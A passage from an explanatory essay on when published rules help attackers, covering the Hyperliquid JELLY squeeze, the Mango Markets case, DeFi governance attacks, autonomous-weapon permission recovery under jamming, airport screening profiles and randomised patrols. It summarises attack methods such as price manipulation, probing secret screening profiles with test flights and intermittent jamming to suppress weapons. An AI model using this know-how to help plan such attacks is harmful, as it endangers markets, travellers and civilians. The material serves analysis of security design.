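The trader took a large short position in JELLY, a little-traded joke coin, while holding $4.85 million of the coin, according to the analysts Lookonchain, cited by CoinDesk (2025). The trader then bought more JELLY on other exchanges, where small purchases could move the price. As the price rose, the short position failed and HLP took it over. The trader kept buying, which raised the value of their own coins and increased HLP's losses.

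The fund was now short 392 million JELLY. FXStreet (2025) reported that the trader had an unrealised profit of $8.2 million and that some users feared the fund could lose everything if the price kept rising. Two large exchanges, Binance and OKX, had begun offering bets on JELLY. Estimates of the fund's largest unrealised loss ranged from about $10 million to $13.5 million (CoinDesk).

### Overriding the market

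Hyperliquid's validators, who run the computers that maintain its blockchain, voted to close the JELLY market. They settled every position at $0.0095, the price at which the trader had opened the short. The fund ended with a $703,000 profit, according to FXStreet's *Hyperliquid escapes liquidity crisis following JELLYJELLY short-squeeze, delists token* (2025).

CoinDesk gave the market price at the time as $0.50, probably by mistake. At that price, a short position of 392 million coins would have lost more than $190 million, while the reported losses fit a price of four or five cents. The Defiant reported that Hyperliquid later used a closing price of $0.037555. At that price, the fund would have lost about $10.3 million, so the validators' decision was worth about $11 million to the fund.

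That money would otherwise have gone to traders who had bet on a rise, including some who had no part in the attack. Hyperliquid's foundation promised to refund these traders as if their positions had settled at the closing price. It excluded accounts it had flagged as suspicious, so the operators decided who qualified for a refund.

Critics objected more to the power the operators had used than to the refunds. Users had accepted a published rule for failing positions, and the operators set its result aside when it became expensive. Gracy Chen, who runs the competing exchange Bitget, said that forcing settlement at a favourable price "sets a dangerous precedent" and compared Hyperliquid to FTX, an exchange that collapsed in 2022. As a rival, Chen had a commercial interest in saying so, but Blockworks also thought the episode had revealed the limits of Hyperliquid's decentralisation.

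The decision is easier to defend from the point of view of people with savings in the fund, because following the rule would have given their money to someone who had manipulated the price. An override also discourages later attackers, who can't be sure of keeping what they win. But honest traders face the same uncertainty, and in the middle of the crisis the validators chose a price that turned the fund's loss into a profit. They could have closed the market at a price from before the manipulation that didn't leave the fund better off, or agreed in advance on how to set the price.

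Hyperliquid then turned part of the override into a public rule. AMBCrypto reported that the system now removes a market automatically if enough validators vote for it, and that several validators tested this on another coin on 29 March. Users can see the vote, and validators are expected to announce their intentions in advance. This makes the validators' power easier to scrutinise, but an early announcement gives an attacker time to close their positions.

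### Whether using the rules is theft

The JELLY trader and the Beanstalk attacker both did things that the programs allowed. The writer Gerard said that the Beanstalk attacker "completely obeyed the project's rules". Some supporters of DeFi go further and say that "code is law", meaning that whatever a program permits is legitimate. An American prosecution has tested this idea.

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a lending and trading program. He traded with himself to push up the price of Mango's own token, then borrowed against positions whose value had risen with it. Mango's mistake was similar to Beanstalk's, because it treated the collateral's price at one moment as its real value. Eisenberg called this a legal trading strategy, but a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud in April 2024. In Bloomberg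 Law's *Crypto Trader's Fraud Conviction Undercuts Exchange Code Defense* (2024), the lawyer Jonathan Schmalfeld objected that Eisenberg "didn't even lie to the machine."

On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three convictions. He set aside the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, so this part of the ruling did not endorse "code is law". Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that the Justice Department could still bring those charges again.

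Only the wire fraud acquittal bears on published rules. Subramanian found no evidence that Eisenberg had made a false statement to Mango. The program had no terms of service, and nothing at the trial showed that pressing its "borrow" button meant promising to repay. Eisenberg also had not misstated the value of the collateral, since the program measured it automatically.

Prosecutors appealed against the acquittal and filed their brief on 22 December 2025. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, they argue that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide included instructions for borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. They also compare Mango's code with the software that banks use to approve loans, and point out that people could pause or change Mango's code, as they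 did after Eisenberg's trades. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

Even if the acquittal stands, it protects traders less than "code is law" suggests. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court did not consider Mango's code relevant to whether Eisenberg had lawfully affected prices on other exchanges. The JELLY trader also bought coins elsewhere to move the price, so Hyperliquid's rules might be a poor defence for those purchases.

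The dispute over the user guide gives designers a practical reason to publish written terms along with their code. Eisenberg was acquitted partly because no written statement set out what users had agreed to. Clear terms would not have stopped his trades, which the code allowed, but they might have made it easier to prosecute him or recover the money.

### What the openness was worth

The public explanations of these losses were unusually thorough. The blockchain recorded every step of the Beanstalk theft, so outsiders could work out what had happened without the project's help. To explain the flaw, gmhacker.eth rebuilt a simpler version of the attack on a copy of the blockchain and made a simulated profit of $42 million. Neil Smith couldn't demonstrate the brake-link flaw this way because he had no copy of a working railway.

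Other projects can also copy the repairs. OpenZeppelin, which publishes standard components for smart contracts, offers a voting system that waits for a period after each proposal, then counts votes by what people held when voting opened. The delay gives holders time to acquire or delegate votes, and the fixed count stops attackers from voting with flash loans. Developers can use this system without having thought of the attack. An attacker gains almost nothing by reading it, and although they can still buy votes or borrow them for longer, they then have to pay for them and risk a fall in the price.

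Fixing the count does not stop every attack on voting. In May 2023 an attacker took over the voting system of Tornado Cash, a program for making payments harder to trace, with a proposal that looked routine. Stephens explains that the proposal hid a way to change its own code after the vote, and the changed code gave the attacker 1.2 million votes against 700,000 genuine ones. Voters could read this proposal, unlike Beanstalk's, but they missed what it would do.

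A cap on position size would similarly protect a backstop like Hyperliquid's from someone who knows the rule. The fund's loss is the number of coins it is short multiplied by the rise in price. If the exchange had limited the position to a tenth of its size, the same rise would have cost the fund $1.35 million instead of $13.5 million, and the attacker would still have had to spend as much to move the price. The cap needs to be lower for thinly traded coins and to apply to all traders' combined positions, since one person can open many accounts. Hyperliquid promised changes to its risk management after the episode.

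Keeping the rules secret would have been a weak substitute for any of these repairs. Beanstalk could have withheld its white paper and readable code, but the compiled program would still have been on every computer that ran it, and an attacker willing to spend weeks studying it for a chance at $77 million could have worked out the rules. Hyperliquid records liquidations publicly, so a trader could have inferred the backstop rule from earlier liquidations or tested it with a small position. Hiding the rules would also have kept honest users from noticing that Beanstalk counted borrowed votes.

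## Autonomous weapons: losing and regaining permission to act

Armed forces publish general rules for their autonomous weapons but keep most of the details secret, whereas almost everything about a smart contract is public. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. Like a train or a network defender, it may have to stop when something interferes with it, so an enemy has good reason to learn what makes it stop and what lets it start again.

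### What a permission state is

In August 2026 Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, wrote about this problem for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point. Oktenli uses the term "permission state" for the set of actions that a weapon's software may take without fresh human input. Legal authority stays with commanders and operators. As the permission state changes, the weapon's authority ceiling can fall and rise again during a single flight.

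Oktenli's example is a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles an area until it finds a target and then flies into it. A commander has approved limits on when it may attack. Then its radio link drops, its satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys confuse its sensors. The software correctly withdraws permission for the drone's most serious actions. A few seconds later, one clean position reading arrives, and the software needs a rule for whether the drone may attack again.

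### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main public American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete each engagement within time, area and other limits that match its commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must end the engagement or get more input from its operator before continuing. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, notes that the 2012 version limited only the time, and that "sufficient confidence" is a softer requirement than the earlier "ensure".

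An enemy who reads this passage learns that jamming a weapon's radio link leaves the weapon no option but to end the engagement, because it can't ask its operator for input. But the passage gives no times, distances or thresholds, so the enemy doesn't learn how much interference is enough.

The Pentagon has long expected enemies to interfere with autonomous weapons. The 2012 version of its policy on these weapons, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, listed jamming, decoys and spoofing (sending false signals) among the possible causes of failure. The 2023 version requires weapons to work as expected against "adaptive adversaries". According to Oktenli, the Pentagon's newer testing procedures also cover electronic attack and degraded operation, but they don't explicitly require testers to track a weapon's permission state over time.

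In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the order to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* still described the update as upcoming in the week of the deadline. As of early December 2026, the January 2023 text appears to be the latest public version, although a newer one may exist. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so some of the new policy will be secret.

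### Losing permission quickly and regaining it slowly

Oktenli proposes that a weapon's permissions should "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". A weapon should lose a permission as soon as the evidence for it fails, and get it back only when the evidence has been good for long enough, an independent source has confirmed it, an operator has given fresh input, or some combination of these.

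One reason to make permission harder to regain than to lose is that a weapon might otherwise gain and lose it rapidly when its evidence hovers around a threshold. Oktenli calls this "permission flapping". Engineers prevent the same problem in heating systems with two thresholds. A thermostat might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that small changes around 20 don't keep switching it.

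An enemy could also deliberately make the weapon lose and regain permission to attack. If a single good reading restores full permission, an enemy who controls the jamming can influence when the weapon may attack. They might pause the jamming while the weapon is tracking a decoy, so that it is wasted on the decoy, or while its information about nearby civilians is out of date.

Oktenli would also tie each permission to the evidence that justified it. If the target track, the navigation fix or the software version changes before the attack, the permission would lapse until new evidence supports it. Testers would chart the weapon's permissions during simulated attacks to check whether they shrink when they should and whether they return too early. Oktenli doesn't propose a single recovery delay, since a short-range defence against a mass attack needs a different rule from a drone flying near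 civilians. The essay reports no trials, so the case for slow recovery rests on reasoning about how an enemy would behave.

### The objection that an enemy will jam continuously

Oktenli raises the objection that if an enemy knows interference narrows a weapon's permissions, they can jam continuously to create a safe area for themselves.

The objection is serious because armed forces want autonomy in large part to withstand jamming. CSIS points out that today's unmanned systems depend on a continuous link to an operator, and most crash or drift off course without it. An autonomous weapon that stopped attacking whenever someone jammed it would lose much of its advantage over those systems.

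Oktenli replies that the enemy is already jamming, and that leaving a weapon with full permission "simply converts uncertainty into permission" without defeating the jamming. The better answer is to design a useful reduced mode before the mission, in which the weapon loses only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. A weapon that may no longer attack could still navigate, watch, track a target, pass on data or fly to a safe area. It might even be allowed to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed.

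In an earlier essay for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli proposed a related safeguard, in which the weapon would pause for a set time before a high-stakes action and abort if authorisation didn't arrive. The pause is meant to give supervisors time to intervene, because otherwise supervision becomes a formality that "the enemy can plan around". But an enemy who can delay the authorisation could exploit the pause to make the weapon abort.

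The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* recommends nearly the opposite for satellites. When jamming or distance makes human approval impossible, the satellite would decide for itself and keep a secure record for commanders to audit later. It could then defend itself without a link, but an enemy who knew the rule could cut the link to make the satellite act alone, perhaps hoping to provoke an incident.

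### What a recovery delay costs

A simple calculation shows what slow recovery gives up. Suppose interference lasts 2 seconds in every 20. The weapon loses full permission as soon as the interference starts and regains it k seconds after the interference ends. It is therefore without full permission for 2 + k seconds in each cycle, and the share of time it has full permission is

(20 − 2 − k)/20 = (18 − k)/20

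or zero if k is 18 or more. The last column of the table shows how much interference an enemy would need to keep the weapon from ever regaining full permission, using bursts of 2 seconds.

| Recovery delay (k) | Time with full permission, if interference lasts 2 seconds in every 20 | Good evidence needed to regain permission | Interference needed to suppress the weapon completely |
|---|---|---|---|
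| 0 seconds | 90% | One good reading | Continuous |
| 8 seconds | 50% | 8 seconds | 2 seconds in every 10 |
| 18 seconds | None | 18 seconds | 2 seconds in every 20 |

Two seconds of interference leave the weapon without permission to act for 2 seconds if permission returns immediately afterward, or 20 seconds if there is an 18-second delay before it returns. Kuzmanovic and Knightly measured a similar effect on real networks, where brief bursts of traffic exploited the fixed wait in the internet's retransmission timer.

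Oktenli presents slow recovery partly as a defence against intermittent interference, which can require fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate. Slow recovery helps if the enemy wants the weapon to regain permission too early, because a brief interval without interference is no longer enough to restore it. But if the enemy only wants to stop the weapon from attacking, slow recovery makes intermittent interference more effective. The objection about continuous jamming therefore understates the problem, because an enemy who knows the delay may need to jam only a tenth of the time.

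The right delay depends on which mistake is worse. A drone near civilians can often attack later, but it can't undo an attack on the wrong target, so a long delay makes sense. For a weapon that shoots down incoming missiles, 20 seconds without permission to fire may be longer than the whole attack.

The value of the reduced mode varies in the same way. If a surveillance drone's reduced mode is 60 per cent as useful as its full mode, a delay of 8 seconds leaves the drone with 80 per cent of its usefulness on average, and a delay of 18 seconds leaves it with 60 per cent. Oktenli's reply works well for that drone but badly for a missile defence, because tracking a missile without firing at it doesn't protect anyone.

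Missile defences may also get less scrutiny from senior officials. Directive 3000.09 normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary approval and testing, which would have to catch a badly chosen recovery delay.

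Confirmation from an independent source can make the trade-off less severe. If a second sensor, unaffected by the interference, let the weapon recover safely after 4 seconds, the weapon would have full permission 70 per cent of the time. Fresh input from an operator could do the same, but only if the link was working.

The calculation covers one weapon, and a group could do better or worse. If one burst affects a whole group and every weapon has the same delay, they all lose and regain permission together. Weapons with different sensors or delays would be harder to suppress at once. CSIS wants the updated directive to cover software that chooses targets and directs many drones, as well as the drones themselves. If such software had a single permission state for all its drones, interference with the software's information could stop them all.

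### Why rules of engagement are secret

Rules of engagement are orders that tell military commanders when and how they may use force. CSIS's *Rethinking Rules of Engagement for Space* explains that standing rules are always in effect and mainly cover self-defence, while mission-specific rules apply only when commanders have authority to carry out a particular mission. The rules usually keep junior commanders from making decisions with strategic consequences, to avoid unintended escalation.

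Officials have rarely explained why the detailed rules are secret, but reporting on space weapons suggests two reasons. Breaking Defense's *US loosens some rules for offensive counterspace ops, wargaming*, based on more than a dozen sources, found that classification obscures how far presidents have delegated authority to use these weapons. Former officials said that small groups with high security clearances used to plan any offensive use separately, because details of the United States' weapons are highly classified. A published rule about when to use a weapon could reveal that the weapon exists.

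The second reason is that the rules change. Scott Pace, a former head of the National Space Council, told Breaking Defense that rules for an armed conflict can change "in real time as conditions warrant". If the armed forces published these rules, they would have to announce each change to the enemy or leave the public version out of date.

An enemy who knows exactly which actions trigger a response can stop just short of them, just as a thief with a stolen card can keep each purchase below the amount that requires a PIN.

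The Pentagon treats autonomous weapons in much the same way. It publishes the directive, but a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive therefore shows how the Pentagon approves weapons, but not which weapons it has approved or how they recover from jamming.

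The same calculation shows roughly how much it helps to keep a recovery delay secret. An enemy who knows that the delay is 18 seconds can suppress the weapon by jamming for 2 seconds in every 20. An enemy who knows only that the delay is at least 4 seconds has to jam for 2 seconds in every 6 to be sure of suppressing it. Secrecy more than triples the jamming required, which makes the jammer easier to find, but it doesn't prevent the attack.

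That advantage lasts until the enemy works out the delay, which may not take long if the weapons are cheap drones. According to *Defining Autonomy*, Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and an opponent facing autonomous weapons in those numbers would have many chances to watch them or examine captured ones.

The owner could change the delay once the enemy had learned it. But under the directive, a modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms or the countermeasures it is likely to face have changed beyond what the earlier approval covers. Officials could avoid some of these reviews by approving a range of delays at the start, as long as every delay in the range was safe. The delay would then work a little like the changeable key in Kerckhoffs's principle, though an enemy could learn each new value by watching the weapon.

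### Authority profiles that allies would publish

Countries that fight together need to know more about each other's weapons than the public does. Oktenli's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (Global Security Review, July 2026) describes an exercise in which Australia, Britain and the United States tested about thirty autonomous systems. In earlier exercises in the series, the three navies had shown that they could control one another's systems. Each country gives its machines its own rules, so one machine in a combined force might attack a ship or aircraft that another would leave alone.

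Oktenli proposes that each ally publish a "national authority profile", a standard declaration of the kinds of engagement its systems may carry out, the conditions that trigger human review, and the ways to recall a pending action. The profile resembles the declared limits that Kang and colleagues propose for software defenders, but each one would cover a whole country.

The same article contains a good argument against publishing the profiles. Oktenli warns that visible differences between national rules give adversaries "a map of where the alliance hesitates". An adversary could design a provocation that one ally's machines would react to and another's would not, then learn more from the response. Oktenli says China and Russia already use pressure short of armed conflict, such as swarms of militia boats, because they can exploit uncertainty about how an alliance will respond.

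Publishing the profiles would make this map more accurate unless the allies first agreed on common rules that removed the important differences, leaving an adversary fewer to exploit. If they can't agree, they can still exchange the profiles in confidence. Oktenli says that coalition commanders and systems need to be able to rely on the profiles before operating together, and a confidential exchange would meet that need.

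Oktenli also wants a common procedure that can halt any ally's machine. This would be useful if a machine attacked by mistake, but an enemy who learned to imitate the procedure could stop the whole force. Like the emergency alarm on Poland's railways, the procedure would need secret keys to keep outsiders from using it.

### Which limits allies and lawmakers want in the open

The argument from deterrence is that threats and promises work only if others know about them. Oktenli argues that the United States' promise to defend its allies is more credible if those allies can state clearly how their machines hold fire. Otherwise an ally's machine might start a fight that the United States has to join. An opponent who knows what will draw fire can also avoid doing it by accident.

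This argument supports publishing some limits more than others. A public warning to stay out of an area may deter an attacker, but announcing that machines there lose permission to fire for 18 seconds after each burst of jamming would encourage one.

The legal arguments also mostly concern broad limits and oversight. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparency about how the directive works in practice, limited use of waivers, and a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Other countries can't easily hold a government to limits it keeps secret.

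In June 2026 a US Senate committee approved a draft law that would make several such limits legal requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It was uncertain that summer whether the full Congress would pass it. Publishing these requirements does little to help an enemy, since none of them reveals when a particular weapon stops or resumes.

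Lawyers who review a weapon do need its exact recovery rule, because that rule determines when the weapon may attack without further approval. Oktenli points out that they can examine the rule in secret, because they can do so before anyone uses the weapon. Congress has also provided for disclosure without full publication. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, records an enacted provision on notification of waivers under Directive 3000.09.

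## Airport screening and patrols: rules that are safe to publish

A secret rule can leak through ordinary use. From 1999, American airports used the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which compared passengers with a profile of likely terrorists and flagged a few for a thorough search. The government kept the profile secret, but passengers could tell the system had flagged them when a guard unpacked their bags.

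### Learning a secret profile by flying

*Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) describes how a terrorist group could exploit this. The group sends a member on a flight with no weapon and no plan to do harm. If the system flags that member, the group tries another. Once it finds someone the system consistently doesn't flag, it sends that person on the real attack. The group can do this without ever learning what is in the profile.

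Their model airport has enough staff to search 8 per cent of passengers thoroughly. Under CAPS, the profile selects 6 per cent and a random draw selects the other 2 per cent. The alternative is to choose all 8 per cent at random. Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that a thorough search catches an armed attacker 75 per cent of the time and ordinary screening 25 per cent. If c is the chance that the profile flags the attacker, the chance of catching them under CAPS is

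0.75 × (0.02 + c) + 0.25 × (0.98 − c) = 0.26 + 0.5c

The table includes a profile that flags half of all attackers. Martonosi and Barnett (2006) considered this a plausible first guess in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*

| System | Chance of catching the attacker |
|---|---|
| CAPS, if the attacker has not tested it and c is 50% | 51% |
| CAPS, if the attacker knows that the profile won't flag them | 26% |
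| Random searches only | 29% |
| Random searches only, with ordinary screening improved to catch 40% | 42.8% |

The profile does three percentage points worse than random searches against a group that tests the system, and 22 points better against an attacker who doesn't. (Chakrabarti and Strauss give the first difference as four points, but their own figures differ by three.) The case for dropping the profile depends on how likely attackers are to test it. Chakrabarti and Strauss thought testing was very likely, citing press reports that the September 11 hijackers had taken the same flights beforehand to check that they raised no suspicion.

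A real group could make only a limited number of test flights. Chakrabarti and Strauss didn't know how CAPS scored passengers, so they simulated attacks under several guesses. When a group required four unflagged trips before attacking, CAPS did worse than random searches under every guess, and after six trips the profile was useless.

Random searches are hard to beat this way because the result of one trip doesn't help predict the next. A passenger the guards ignored on ten flights still has an 8 per cent chance of a thorough search on the eleventh. The airport could publish that figure without helping attackers improve their odds.

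Martonosi and Barnett questioned the assumption that a group has unlimited recruits whom the system rates independently, since intelligence services may know that the recruits are connected. They also pointed out that a test flight can discourage an attacker. In their example, ordinary screening catches a lone attacker 20 per cent of the time and a thorough search 85 per cent, and the profile flags the attacker for a thorough search 60 per cent of the time. Without a test flight, the attack succeeds 41 per cent of the time. An attacker who is flagged on a test flight gives up, because they consider a 15 per cent chance of success too low. The attack then goes ahead only 40 per cent of the time and succeeds in 80 per cent of those cases, or 32 per cent overall.

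This result depends on the number of recruits. If the group has two members whom the system rates independently, the chance that at least one escapes the profile is 64 per cent, which raises the overall chance of success to 51 per cent. Martonosi and Barnett say that testing can backfire on groups too, but a larger group has more chances to find someone who escapes the profile.

Both papers favour improving the ordinary screening that every passenger goes through. A group can't find a member who is exempt from this screening, however many test flights its members take.

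### Committing to a random rule

The same reasoning applies when there are too few guards to cover every target. Game theorists model this as a Stackelberg security game, in which the defender commits to a rule and the attacker observes it before choosing a target. If the rule is random, the attacker knows the odds that each target is guarded but not where the guards will be on a given day.

Suppose an airport has two gates and one patrol, which stops any attack at the gate it is guarding. A successful attack costs the airport 2 at gate A and 1 at gate B, and the attacker gains whatever the airport loses. If the patrol guards A with probability p, an attack on A gains 2(1 − p) on average and an attack on B gains p. The attacker picks the better target, so the airport does best by making the two equal:

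2(1 − p) = p, so p = 2/3

| Published rule | Average gain from attacking A | Average gain from attacking B | Airport's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Guard A with probability 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The published random rule works better than the fixed one, but only with the right odds. The coin toss does no better than always guarding gate A, because it leaves the more valuable gate unguarded too often.

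Keeping the odds secret would help the airport only against an attacker who guesses badly. Someone who knows nothing about the patrol can attack A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. The average gain is then 2/3 × 1 if the patrol is at A and 1/3 × 2 if it is at B, which is 2/3 either way. This is an instance of the minimax theorem. When one side's loss is exactly the other's gain, the smallest average loss the defender can guarantee with a known random rule equals the largest average gain the attacker can guarantee without knowing the rule.

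The defender can publish the odds but must hide each draw until it is too late for the attacker to use it. If the attacker can see where the patrol is today and go to the other gate, the airport's average loss under the random rule is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3, which is worse than if it always guarded A. American airports once made a similar mistake. According to *Airline Passenger Screening Can Be Random*, people could read the bar code on a boarding pass to learn whether the passenger would get a full or a limited check. The article suggested rolling dice at the checkpoint instead.

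The random rule also leads to an average loss of 4/3 if attackers strike both gates at once, because one gate is always unguarded, and a third of the time it is the one where an attack does more harm. The right patrol odds also depend on accurate estimates of harm. If an attack on B actually causes a loss of 2, a patrol that spends a third of its time there allows an average loss of 4/3, while splitting its time evenly would reduce that to 1.

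Real attackers and defenders may also value targets differently. For example, an attacker may gain publicity even if the police catch them. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, asked whether a defender then needs one rule for attackers who watch the patrols and another for those who don't. They proved that the best rule against a watcher also works against a non-watcher if the attacker strikes only one target and the defender can drop any target from a patrol's route. The patrols at Los Angeles airport meet the second condition, but air marshals don't because they have to fly complete tours that return to where they started.

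When these conditions fail, the defender may be unable to choose the right rule without knowing whether attackers are watching. In computer experiments, Korzhyk and colleagues found that restrictions on routes rarely caused this problem, but attacks on several targets often did. Even so, a defender who can credibly commit to the best random rule does at least as well against rational attackers as it would if both sides chose without seeing the other's rule.

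### The schedules at Los Angeles airport

The police at Los Angeles International Airport began using schedules of this kind in August 2007 for checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and that November for dog patrols. Before that, they ran one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating order, so anyone who watched for long enough could predict the next one. Asking officers to vary the order themselves would not have been a good fix, because people fall into patterns when they try to choose randomly.

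*Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes the software, ARMOR. The police estimate how much harm an attack would do in each place and what different types of attacker would gain. ARMOR then calculates the best odds for each combination of checkpoints, assuming that attackers will learn these odds, and uses them to draw a random schedule. With three roads and two checkpoints, it might cover the two most important roads 70 per cent of the time and each of the other two pairs of roads 15 per cent of the time. Officers can override the schedule based on specific intelligence, and ARMOR warns them when an override conflicts strongly with the calculated odds.

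In the developers' model, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR protected the airport better than six teams assigned to terminals with equal odds. If the model is right, this shows how much the weighting matters. But the comparison used the same assumptions about attackers as the software, so it couldn't test them.

*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reviewed the other evidence. In laboratory experiments, volunteers played attackers who chose where to strike at gold guarded by pirates. Assigning guards by ARMOR's odds worked better than assigning them by equal odds, whether the players could observe the defence perfectly, partly or not at all. The results support using the method against real people, who don't always choose the best target, although paid volunteers may not behave like terrorists.

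Evidence from the airport itself was weaker. In January 2009, seven stops at checkpoints turned up firearms and led to five arrests. Nobody knew how many weapons had passed undetected. A larger security budget had also allowed the police to run several checkpoints at once instead of one. Taylor and colleagues, two of whom had helped build ARMOR, thought that switching it off on some days for comparison would be impractical and perhaps unethical. They had no measure of how many attackers it deterred, what it cost, or any delays it caused travellers. Security experts and police managers praised it, but their opinions don't show how much it reduced the risk.

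Taylor and colleagues also wrote that "knowing about the system does not reduce its effectiveness", and the police did not hide the system from television stations and newspapers. But the publicity didn't include the odds, and details such as the number of attacker types stayed secret. The Los Angeles case therefore doesn't show what happens when a defender publishes everything. Attackers could have estimated the odds by watching, but not quickly. Pita and colleagues recorded the police using one checkpoint about 5 per cent of the time in one week and 24 per cent the next.

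### People who adapt to a known test

A patrol has no reason to help an attacker get past it. A bank or university that publishes its rule has a harder problem, because it wants to accept many of the people who try to satisfy the rule. Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into groups, such as loans to approve or refuse.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, which predicts success at school. Once parents know this, they can fill the attic with books that nobody reads. In the paper's model, a player called Jury publishes a classifier, and then a second player, Contestant, can change their features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and refusal −1, so Contestant gains from any change that wins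 acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury can anticipate this and choose a classifier that works after people have adapted.

In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) describe a test in which people who score at least 50 without gaming it are qualified. If everyone can add at most two points by gaming the test, a published pass mark of 52 sorts them perfectly, because someone who starts at 50 can reach it and someone who starts at 49 can't. The drawback is that qualified people who start below 52 have to put effort into gaming the test to pass.

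Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to compute a nearly optimal rule when the costs of changing have a simple structure, such as the price of extra books. They proved that for costs in general, even finding a good approximation is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always works. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticised the simple structure as unrealistic, because it implies that changing between any two sets of features is free in at least one direction.

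Hardt and colleagues also warned that secrecy "is not a robust solution", since outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme, Nair and colleagues showed that secrecy can also make a classifier less accurate. They call the increase in its error rate the price of opacity.

The test with a pass mark of 52 shows how this happens. Suppose the examiner keeps the mark secret, and a qualified person who scores 50 guesses from friends' results that it is 51. They raise their score to 51 and fail, although they could have reached 52 if they had known the mark. The examiner set a high mark expecting qualified people to raise their scores to meet it, but secrecy prevents some of them from doing that. Small errors in people's guesses can change many results, because those who adapt end up with scores close to the mark.

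Ghalme and colleagues tested the effect of keeping a classifier's rule secret, using 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper and simulated applicants who learned the rule from other people's results. Secrecy lowered the classifier's accuracy by about nine percentage points when each applicant saw only a few results, and still by about four points when each saw 4,096. Applicants with few contacts suffered most. When applicants had very little information, the classifier refused about half of the creditworthy ones it would have approved under an open rule.

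Secrecy does not always have this effect. Ghalme and colleagues proved that it lowers accuracy if it changes enough people's results relative to the number of errors the classifier would make anyway, but they also found cases in which it raised accuracy. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) similarly found that full disclosure is sometimes best and partial disclosure is sometimes better. For example, a lender might truthfully say that it ignores collateral but reveal nothing else.

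Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied a decision-maker who keeps updating a hidden rule while people respond to a weighted average of the old ones. Each older rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. For methods that make no random choices, hiding the current rule can, in the worst case, multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. This is not a forecast for a typical bank.

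These results apply only partly to security. Secrecy hurts a bank because it misleads good applicants, but an airport benefits when an attacker misjudges its defences. The results apply more directly to safety rules that honest people have to satisfy, such as the checks on a bank card.

*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) is closer to the airport problem. Geary and Gouk propose publishing a set of classifiers and the probability of using each, then drawing one at random for every decision. The best random rule is never worse than the best fixed one, because a fixed rule is a random rule that always picks the same classifier. In one of their artificial examples, mixing two classifiers reduced the error rate from 43 to 34 per cent, because many unqualified people found it too hard to satisfy both. On real data, mixing helped when gaming was neither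 very easy nor very hard.

Geary and Gouk also compared the random rule with hiding a fixed classifier. Secrecy sometimes worked better when people acted alone, but lost its advantage once they pooled a few observations. A terrorist group pools observations in much the same way when its members compare test flights. Pooling does not defeat the random rule, because the group already knows the odds and can't learn the next draw from earlier ones.

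### What randomness costs

A random rule can treat two identical people differently. Under Geary and Gouk's scheme, a bank could approve one applicant and refuse another with the same record. This would be hard to justify to the second applicant, even though both had the same chance of approval beforehand. At an airport, a random search usually means a few minutes' delay, and randomness can make the searches fairer. Chakrabarti and Strauss report that the government commission behind passenger profiling recommended some random selection so that no group would be singled out.

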